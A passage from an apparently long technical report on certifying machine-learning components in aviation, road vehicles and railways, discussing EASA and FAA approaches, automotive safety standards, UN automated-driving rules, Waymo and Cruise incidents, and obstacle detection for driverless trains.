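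The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that grant AI even limited operational authority. This position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, in which the system acts and the pilots supervise. The association also rejects "black box" systems whose processing nobody can follow. Read strictly, this would exclude almost every neural network that handles camera images, whereas EASA asks only for as much explanation as the task requires.

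No part of the proposal is in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), was still to come. It matters more to manufacturers than the first because it will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Until then, applicants continue to use Certification Review Items.

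### The draft industry standard

Authorities usually set requirements for applicants and accept an industry standard as one way to meet them. For ordinary software, both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to serve the same purpose for machine-learning components, both on aircraft and in ground systems for air traffic control.

The draft covers only supervised models whose weights stay fixed, up to assurance level C. It fills the gap between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, without replacing either. The first edition also excludes information security and human factors. An applicant whose display uses a machine-learning model would therefore need other guidance on whether pilots trust it too much.

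SAE International and EUROCAE state in their 2025 slides that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Aviation has always avoided giving software a failure rate, and this approach does the same. But a detector that misplaces the corners in 0.4 percent of images is "correct" if its requirements allow that error rate, so the safety of the aircraft depends on whoever set the limit.

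The draft is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents should follow in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that each authority has reservations about the draft. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late to support the European rules. EASA also wants it to reflect a wide range of industry practice and to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic control.

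The FAA's objection concerns the content. It thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on the finished model. At meetings with industry, it named six things that an applicant should specify and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

1. how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data;
2. what the model does inside its ODD, and what it does outside;
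3. the error to expect in use, as a statistical estimate;
4. how much confidence that estimate deserves;
5. how far the output moves when the input changes slightly;
6. whether the data cover every valid input.

The FAA has a good point, because a sound process does not guarantee a sound model. But its own list depends on tests, which cannot confirm a target of 10⁻⁹. An authority needs both kinds of evidence, and the two lists overlap enough that an applicant could probably satisfy both with one set of data and tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the authorities do not agree on that, companies will have to certify everything twice, and some will give up.

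### The FAA's step-by-step approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles and plans but no certification requirements. Under the roadmap, developers should use existing aviation rules except where these prove inadequate. They should begin with uses where a failure would do little harm, so that the agency can learn from real projects before it writes general policy.

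In the roadmap, the FAA also tells developers to treat AI as a computer program, not as a person. It reasons that if a manufacturer describes its product as a copilot, people may start to think the product can be responsible for a mistake, when the designer is responsible. Pilots may also expect the product to fail in the ways a colleague would, but a neural network can make mistakes a colleague wouldn't, such as confusing a hangar wall with a runway.

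The FAA settles new questions in an issue paper, its counterpart to the Certification Review Item. The best-documented case is the Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced a conventional program, which needed a lot of computing, with a small neural network. The company described the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the data and training, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing rules.

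Collins and the FAA deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, the second lowest, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The old program can also calculate the right answer for any flight, so Collins can produce as many reliable labels as it needs, whereas the makers of a runway detector have no such program. The FAA approved a method for showing compliance, not a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the project that existing processes can certify new learned functions, but Cofer works for Collins, and they do not report that any aircraft flies with the network.

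*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a report in the US National Transportation Library, reviews methods of testing and verification, runtime assurance, and plans for handling failures in flight. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, going further than the roadmap, which favours existing rules. The work for the report ended in September 2024, before the first ballot on the draft standard.

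### Has anyone certified a learned component?

The leading candidate is a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean. Cameras film the sky, and a neural network searches the footage for other aircraft, including gliders without transmitters, and warns the pilot. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista.

Daedalean dates the basis for approval to April 2022, when the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a Certification Review Item. In AIN's *AI and Sensors Set To Boost Situational Awareness* (2025), the company said it had applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate (approval of a change to an existing aircraft) for small helicopters. Two weeks later, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that both versions were to meet level C and that the authorities had completed two of four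 audits. The company expected approval by the end of the year.

PilotEye's approval was delayed, and in October 2025 AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners, described it as still going through certification. CAPA recalled that EASA's AI programme manager then spoke of approving a traffic detector in early 2026. In January 2026 the defence company Destinus bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) called Daedalean's technology "certified" in its press release, but named no certificate, authority or aircraft. The release is mostly about missiles, interceptors and drones, so civil approval may no longer be the company's first priority.

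EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI in some detail but does not mention a first approval. EASA says there that industry is "already" exploring AI for assistance to aircrew. An approval may still exist, but the agency would probably have mentioned it, because the first one would be news.

EASA has approved a runway overrun system for Embraer's E2 airliner, but the reported details do not show that it learned anything from data. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026), which reported the approval in July, described the system as using "predictive algorithms". An ordinary program can also predict where an aircraft will stop from its speed, position and braking. The approval could be mistaken for one of the agency's first for AI because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected those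 to include systems that warn of a runway overrun.

The other is ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. According to the FAA's roadmap, its developers used machine learning to produce its risk models. If that counts, machine learning reached certified avionics some time ago. But the aircraft carries a finished table, so engineers can look up the advice for any listed encounter, which they cannot do with a neural network that processes camera images.

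So probably neither authority has yet certified a neural network for flight. If the traffic detector becomes the first, its approval will cover only one frozen network at level C, which adds to the pilot's own lookout and does not steer the aircraft.

### The level C ceiling

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude machine-learned components from levels A and B, as the draft standard does. This rules out using a machine-learned detector to guide an airliner's autopilot to the runway.

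The drafters present the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's reasons are that the industry has little experience of learned components in service and no accepted techniques for assuring them at the higher levels. The time needed for testing supports this caution, since a hundred aircraft could demonstrate level C's target in about four months but would need 34 years to demonstrate level B's. The limit is therefore close to the point where a manufacturer can no longer demonstrate the target by testing.

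The functions for which engineers most want machine learning tend to be more safety-critical than the limit allows. Conventional software already handles less critical tasks, such as recommending cruising altitudes, well enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope for systems that spot unforeseen obstacles and recalculate a safe path, or that relieve a helicopter crew during a demanding rescue. A wrong answer from one of these systems could kill people, but delaying them also harms people if they would have prevented accidents.

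One of two ways around the ceiling is to start with small aircraft. FAA guidance for light aeroplanes, Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E, allows level C software in the smallest single-engine class even where a failure would be catastrophic, because stricter requirements would keep useful safety equipment out of cheap aircraft. A landing aid that uses a neural network might therefore qualify there long before it could on an airliner, if the authorities accept the same reasoning for neural networks.

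The other option is to protect the learned component with an independent item. The limit applies to individual items of software and hardware, and established practice allows a level C item inside a more critical function if an independent, high-assurance item prevents the worst outcome. The taxi-speed checker would be a good example. The case is weaker for two similar networks, because EASA does not reduce the required assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues assigned level D to each of two networks in a level C function, so they would have to show that the networks fail independently.

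Experience below the ceiling might eventually justify raising it, but only if that experience is relevant to the functions above it. Ten years of good advice on cruising altitudes would teach the authorities how to audit a learned component, but almost nothing about whether a network can find a wet runway under a low sun. Airliners could more usefully carry the runway detector as a display with no control over the aircraft, and the runway corners it detects could be checked against the aircraft's recorded position after every landing. If 5,000 aircraft each landed four times a day, they would record 7.3 million approaches a year. If the detector made no dangerous errors and its weights stayed the same, the 3/n rule would support an error rate of one in ten million approaches after about four years. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about 400 years.

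## Rules for road vehicles

Cars on public roads already use neural networks for tasks that EASA would not yet allow them to do in aircraft. In millions of cars, a network finds lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and the car can steer or brake in response. Some cars have no driver. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier.

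### Why cars came first

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. None of these standards sets out how well an automated system must drive, and there is no federal driving test for learned driving systems. Some states require a permit.

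European countries use type approval, so an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. Learned perception has reached those countries' roads mostly in driver-assistance systems. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a driver who uses such a system remains responsible and must keep monitoring the road. The carmaker can therefore argue that the driver will correct the network's errors, but this holds only if the driver is paying attention. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, warns that people mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and pay less attention, as the operator did in the Tempe crash.

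A car can also brake to a stop from 30 miles an hour in about two seconds, whereas an airliner on approach has to keep flying. But stopping safely still depends on the software classifying the situation correctly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that response.

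Perhaps the most important difference is the standard of safety. At 30 miles an hour, the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, some 300 times aviation's 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure covers a single kind of failure and one air crash can kill hundreds of people. But the National Academies committee points out that each field has its own level of tolerable risk. A driving system that only matches human drivers has to demonstrate a much lower level of safety than an automatic landing system does.

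### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car is parking itself at 20 km/h on a rainy evening when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from between two parked cars, six metres ahead. The car needs 5.4 metres to stop, given a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared. But the network takes an extra half second to detect her, which adds 2.8 metres, and the car hits her. This breaks Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's safety requirement for valet parking, which forbids any collision with a pedestrian unless the car is stationary.

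**ISO 26262** deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. In the car park, the engineers might rate severity 2, exposure 4 because pedestrians are always about, and controllability 3 because nobody is at the wheel, which totals 9 and gives ASIL C. They look for faults that could make the detector miss a pedestrian, such as a loose camera cable or a corrupted weight in memory, and add self-tests and error-correcting memory. These measures would not have helped the pedestrian, because the camera and the computer worked as designed and the network gave a dark shape on wet tarmac too low a score.

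**ISO 21448**, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", often shortened to SOTIF. Engineers look for insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the specification or the performance, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. They sort scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight, whom the car detects | Area 2: a pedestrian whom engineers know the car detects late |
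| Unknown | Area 4: an untested scenario that the car would handle | Area 3: an untested scenario that would cause a collision |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 acceptably small. Before the collision, the scenario of a dark coat in the rain was in area 3. The collision moves it to area 2, where engineers can act on it. If they halve the speed to 10 km/h, the car stops within 3.4 metres even with the late detection, and the scenario moves to area 1. They could also add radar, or suspend the service in heavy rain.

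Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody can list what is in it. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed gives some idea of its size. If 10,000 trips revealed 20 triggering conditions that occurred exactly once, about 20 in 10,000 future trips should involve a condition that nobody has recorded. The estimate includes harmless conditions as well as dangerous ones, and it applies only to trips like those already driven.

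**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It treats a data set much like a manufactured part, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For the missed pedestrian, engineers would ask whether anyone had required images of dark clothing on wet ground, whether the collectors had supplied them, and whether the labels were right. If only 40 of 200,000 training images showed such a pedestrian, they would change the data requirement, collect more images, set some aside for testing and retrain the network. They would also consider protection outside the network, such as a runtime monitor. The specification sets no acceptable error rate, so the engineers have to derive one from the whole car's safety requirements.

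**UL 4600**, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case, a structured argument linking safety claims to evidence. It lists many things developers may have forgotten and requires an independent assessment of the argument. The parking system's safety case might claim that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. The collision contradicts that claim, so the company has to find out which evidence was misleading and whether other claims rely on it. The company also needs indicators that would reveal the problem sooner, such as the number of late detections per 1,000 trips. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum risk, so a safety case can be well argued even if its risk target is poor.

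### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

These four standards are voluntary, but a new UN regulation will make a safety case compulsory for automated driving systems in the countries that apply it. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

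Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. The vote in June was unanimous, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft that went to the vote. The manufacturer states the system's ODD and argues that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It supports the argument with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and has to show that its simulator is credible. It also runs an audited safety management system, which consists of documented responsibilities and procedures for finding and reducing risks. After approval, it monitors the cars in service, records safety-related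 data and reports safety-relevant events to the authorities.

The regulation contains few pass marks. For example, it requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but sets no maximum collision rate. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. This approach suits learned systems, since a company could train a network to pass any fixed set of tests. But it leaves much to each authority's judgement, and the other members of the 1958 agreement have to accept the result.

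Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authorities would compare the system with a competent and careful human driver, and it should be at least as safe. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply this standard, so two companies could define the driver differently. Britain has also found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The working group plans to have the guidance adopted in March 2027 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

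In-service monitoring could supply some of the missing numbers. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best sign was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving 88 percent of the time. Crashes are so rare that most individual warnings would still be false. But if a fleet drove closer and closer to other cars, monitoring would reveal the trend long before the fleet's death rate could.

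The European Union already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and for the same reason they supplement tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation. China has gone further towards binding national law with its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver in the conditions they are designed for.

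### Recalls in the United States

The United States voted for the 1998 version, but Sidley Austin thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither.

Most current federal work removes obstacles to driverless cars. Sidley Austin's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists eight planned changes to ten safety standards. One would change the brake standard, which assumes that the car has a pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and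 safety management. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants safety management systems to be mandatory, according to a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), but no federal rule yet requires them.

For now, the main federal tool is the recall. In its order on crash reporting, NHTSA classes driving systems as motor vehicle equipment, so their makers must identify safety defects and recall the affected vehicles. The order also requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026 the agency sought to continue this reporting for three more years, under revised requirements that it described as streamlined (NHTSA, 2026).

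Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides a test of the system. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop sign is out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car passing such a bus. According to the agency's summary, the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was pulling out of, and that the car could not see the lights or the sign.

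Waymo's engineers must have known the law on school buses, and a network can easily recognise a large yellow bus. The evidence seems not to have covered a combination of the bus, the car's position and a hidden signal. An ODD that lists "school buses: included" does not reveal such a gap. A cautious rule would have helped, such as treating every stopped school bus as loading until the car's sensors show otherwise.

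Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five in November after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Violations continued after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

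The recall was useful because regulators acted on what the cars did in traffic and one update could reach the whole fleet, but NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the company installs it. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with loading buses, without a violation, to show that its cars pass illegally less than once in 1,000 encounters. On the road, those encounters would involve children, so the company should run as many as possible on a test track and in simulation.

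A European authority might also have missed the problem, since it would have examined the same company's list of scenarios. But under UN Regulation 156, when an update affects the approval, the European authority would decide whether the new version needs further tests.

### What the operators' crash rates show

Operators argue that such cases should not obscure their overall record. In the most detailed study, published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same areas. They took the data on Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and the data on human drivers' crashes from police records. They counted only crashes on the kinds of road that Waymo used and adjusted for where in each city its cars drove.

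Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. The interval is wide because there were few of these crashes.

An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend less on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26. Property damage claims were still 86 percent lower, and injury claims 90 percent lower, than for people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

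These differences are too large to dismiss, but the studies leave several questions open:

- **Who did the work.** Waymo's employees wrote or helped to write both studies. Outsiders can check the reported crashes more easily than the miles or the adjustments.
- **Missing human crashes.** The police never hear of many minor crashes, so researchers raise the human rate. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this raises the human rate by 47 percent, and an advantage of 80 percent after the correction would be about 71 percent without it.
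- **Which humans.** The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The UN guidance asks for a competent and careful driver, who crashes less.
- **Deaths.** At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would bring about 0.6 deaths, so the study cannot settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer. Kalra and Paddock's calculation calls for 275 million miles without one.
- **Changing conditions.** Waymo updated its software during the study and has since moved to new cities and faster roads.

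A poor comparison can make a driver-assistance system look safer even when it has no effect on safety. For years, Tesla compared the crash rate per mile when its driver assistance was on to the average for all American driving. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in towns and 0.5 times per million miles on motorways, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 1.25. If 90 percent of the miles driven with an assistance system are on motorways, and the system has no effect on safety, its crash rate is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, so it appears to prevent almost half of all crashes.

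An average crash rate, even a sound one, is weak evidence about any particular hazard. In September 2023, Cruise reported 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. Within weeks, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo's school-bus violations injured nobody, so its injury rates do not include them. An authority needs crash rates to judge whether a fleet is safer than the drivers it replaces, and scenario evidence to find hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

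### Driving models trained end to end

Scenario evidence is easier to interpret when engineers can see where an error began. In a conventional driving system, one component detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. Some developers, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, now train one large model to turn camera images into a path or steering and braking commands. According to a paper from Japan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these end-to-end models respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

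With separate components, engineers can require the detector to report the pedestrian in the dark coat within a fifth of a second and test that output. An end-to-end model may output only a path along which the car fails to slow down. The model may have missed her, expected her to step back, or detected her but given her too little weight. Engineers would need different data to correct each fault. Because one model does the whole task, retraining it invalidates all the earlier test results.

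Testing is also harder. Developers often begin by training the model to imitate human drivers, and can score it on how closely its next move matches theirs. Suppose it makes the wrong move once in 1,000 decisions. If each mistake stays isolated, it averages 0.1 wrong moves over 100 decisions. But a mistake can put the car in a position no careful driver would have been in, where the model has no examples to follow. If every later decision is then wrong as well, the average rises to about five. A good imitation score is therefore weak evidence that the model drives well, and developers have to test it in a simulator or on a track, where its own decisions affect the situations it faces next.

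They propose three main ways to argue that such a model is safe. The first is to restore some intermediate outputs. Waymo, for example, trains its model end to end but keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads inside it. Engineers can test those descriptions, but a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the planned path takes her into account. To check that, engineers can remove her from a recorded scene and see whether the path changes.

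The second is an independent checker. Nvidia's system for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end model beside a conventional safety system that can restrain it. Like the checker for the taxiing aircraft, the safety system protects only against hazards it can measure without the model.

The third is to make the argument about the whole vehicle, using large numbers of simulated and real scenarios. The UN regulation is technology-neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), so it allows this. Some developers generate the scenarios with a learned model of the world, which can produce rare events cheaply. However, if they train that model on the same recordings as the driving model, both may lack examples of wet tarmac and dark coats.

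The strongest case would combine all three, because whole-vehicle tests alone put a limit only on failures in scenarios like those tested.

Regulators have barely begun to decide what they will accept. Japan proposes to identify the issues and then discuss possible requirements before amending the regulation. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a management system for AI that would cover data, development, verification and changes, so that manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. This would save them a lot of work, but an audit of a company's procedures cannot establish whether its newest model still behaves correctly, for example by stopping for a school bus.

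## Rules for railways and defence

A train cannot swerve as a car can, and its steel wheels grip the rails poorly, so it needs much more distance to brake than a car, which can usually stop within the distance its cameras cover. At 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second), a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared takes just over a minute to stop and travels 44.4²/(2 × 0.7), or about 1,410 metres, in that time.

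Railways rely mainly on keeping the track clear. Signals keep trains apart, barriers close level crossings, and the driver watches for other obstacles, such as a fallen tree or a trespasser. Grades of automation (GoA) run from GoA0, with no automation, to GoA4, with no staff on board. From GoA3 upwards there is no driver at the front, so on open track the train has to detect obstacles itself. Engineers expect to use learned components for this.

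### Three ways to accept a risk

A company that makes a significant change to a European railway has to follow the common safety method in Regulation 402/2013. The company lists the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable, and an independent body assesses its work. The company can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways. Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* why each is awkward for a learned obstacle detector.

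| Way of accepting the risk | What the company shows | Difficulty for obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It followed a recognised standard that controls the hazard | No such standard covers safety-critical learned components |
| Reference system | The new system is at least as safe as a similar one with a good record | Driverless metros run on protected track, and drivers' performance is hard to measure |
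| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated frequency and severity of harm meet a stated criterion | Railways have few data on obstacles |

The main railway standards are EN 50126 for the life cycle of a whole system, EN 50129 for signalling electronics and EN 50716 for software. An annex to EN 50716 (2023) describes the difficulties of AI in general terms, but the standard gives no instructions for developing or certifying a learned component. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt the guidance that carmakers and aviation engineers are writing.

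### The driver as a reference

The driver is the obvious reference for judging the detector, which would take over the driver's lookout. However, railways record collisions but seldom record the obstacles for which a driver stopped in time. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate the number of these unrecorded stops from 611 collision records in one European region.

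They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or on a curve, where they see at most 100 to 150 metres ahead. Every obstacle there ends in a collision, so the collision rate shows how common obstacles are. If obstacles are equally common on straight track in daylight, any shortfall in collisions there must be the drivers' doing. Trains did 41.55 percent of their running on straight track in daylight but had only 33.72 percent of their collisions there. In good visibility, drivers therefore avoided

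1 − (33.72/41.55) / (66.28/58.45) ≈ 28%

of collisions, with a range of 16 to 40 percent. Over all conditions, they avoided about 12 percent.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that obstacles are equally common everywhere. If they were 20 percent more common on straight track in daylight, drivers would have avoided 40 percent of collisions there, and if they were 20 percent rarer, about 11 percent. The published figures allow a partial check of this assumption. If it holds, and drivers are equally unable to avoid collisions on daytime curves, night-time straights and night-time curves, the collision rates per distance travelled should be similar. They are 1.07, 1.15 and 1.25 times the average, and differences of that size could be chance. Comparing daytime straights only with daytime curves removes the effect of people and animals being active at different hours, and lowers the estimated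 share of collisions avoided from 28 to 24 percent.

The railway's staff also had no common definitions for the records, and the categories include thrown stones, which no driver could avoid by braking. Lahneche and colleagues set the limit for a curve at a radius of 10 km, a bend so gentle that a driver on open ground could often see across it. Four of the six authors work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a modest benchmark.

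Thomas and Conrad mention an assumption much more favourable to drivers, that they make one error in 1,000 hours. That figure measures drivers' mistakes, whereas Lahneche and colleagues count collisions, many of which even an alert driver could not have prevented. The choice matters because European law requires that a change should not lower the railway's overall level of safety. A detector that prevented 28 percent of collisions in good visibility might meet that requirement, though passengers and newspapers would probably expect more.

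### Seeing far enough

At 1,410 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall takes up 0.07 degrees of the view. In the runway detector's camera, which has 512 pixels across 40 degrees, the person would be less than one pixel tall. To make the person 20 pixels tall, a camera with 2,000 pixels across would have to narrow its view to about 7 degrees. On a curve with a radius of 2 km, the track at that distance lies about 20 degrees to one side, so the camera would also have to turn to follow it. Trees or a cutting might still hide the track.

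A late detection is still useful. If the brakes act at once, the train from the first example hits the obstacle at these speeds:

| Distance at detection | Speed at impact | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 151 km/h | 89% |
| 500 m | 129 km/h | 65% |
| 1,000 m | 86 km/h | 29% |
| 1,410 m | 0 km/h | 0% |

Lahneche and colleagues argue that even delayed braking makes an accident less severe and a derailment less likely. This is a good argument when the danger is to passengers, as when a train is about to hit a tree, but a weak one when a person is on the track, because that person would be very unlikely to survive an impact at 86 km/h.

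Detectors on the train cannot prevent some collisions. A person who steps onto the track ten seconds before the train arrives is 440 metres ahead of it, too close for the train to stop. Equipment beside the track can help at known danger points. British railways already use radar at some level crossings to check that the road is clear before a signaller lets a train through.

### A target for the detector

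Because there is no code of practice and the reference is disputed, a company has to estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2023 analysis that assigned automated driving functions levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn settled on a 1 percent probability of failure on demand, which means the system may miss at most one dangerous obstacle in 100.

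Figures from Lahneche and colleagues help convert this into an hourly rate. The region they studied had 921 recorded accidents in about 800,000 hours of running, or one every 870 hours. If drivers avoided 12 percent of collisions, a train met an obstacle about every 770 hours. A detector that missed 1 percent of obstacles would miss one every 77,000 hours, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is more than 10,000 times stricter, though many of these obstacles are animals and branches that don't harm passengers.

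A company could realistically test such a detector. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent encounters without a miss would be enough, provided that they resemble those in service, so testing only with dummies on a sunny track would not be sufficient.

Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the ODD into very small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. One part might cover a crouching adult in dark clothing, 300 to 400 metres away, in rain at dusk. An assessor could then trace a requirement at least as far as a set of images and a test result. But 50 parts would need 15,000 encounters to reach the same confidence in each, and the number of parts grows as quickly as the combinations in a data set. Thomas and Conrad think these measures might qualify a learned component for the lowest grade of integrity, or perhaps slightly more. The rest of the required integrity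 would have to come from the architecture, such as a conventional checker or a comparison with maps.

The detector also has to avoid triggering unnecessary braking. A system that stopped the train for every plastic bag would miss no obstacles, but it could injure standing passengers and would block the line.

### Approving a whole train

European authorities approve vehicles and fixed installations, never a detector by itself. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a paper for the 2024 International Railway Safety Council conference, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority EPSF explain why this matters for learned components. They imagine a detector with six possible outputs: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. For smoke it speeds up to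 the permitted maximum, presumably to carry its passengers clear of a fire.

| What is on the track | What the detector reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Tree | The train brakes, as it should |
| Human | No obstacle | The train carries on |
| Human | Smoke | The train speeds up |
| Smoke | Rock | The train stops in the smoke |

A detector that is right 90 percent of the time and only ever confuses people with animals is therefore safer than one that is right 99 percent of the time but occasionally mistakes a person for smoke. An assessor who looked only at the detector could not know this, because the danger depends on how the train responds to each output.

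Boucault and colleagues derive four requirements from this approach. The company must demonstrate the detector's accuracy for a stated "area of use", which works like an ODD, monitor that accuracy in service, and be able to reproduce the detector's behaviour after an accident. Staff must also have the skills and tools to question the output. This fourth requirement also matters for systems that only advise people. If a learned system for inspecting rails misses a crack, the inspector receives no report to question.

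These requirements come with 15 open questions, including how many tests are enough and whether a certificate needs periodic review. A company applying for certification in France would know what the authority will ask, but not which answers it will accept.

### The safe.trAIn project

The most complete attempt at answers came from safe.trAIn, a German government-funded project that ended in March 2025. Its partners built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), by Siemens engineers Zeller and Schnitzer, describes the safety case.

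The project used a method that *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes in more detail. Engineers start with a list of 22 known weaknesses of learned components and translate each one into goals for the particular train. For example, "lack of robustness" might become a limit on how many people the train fails to detect in fog. The engineers then write a checkable requirement, with a threshold where possible, and choose a measurement or countermeasure for the right stage of development. In the safety case, they argue that the train is safe because they have dealt with every weakness on the list.

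| Outcome | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
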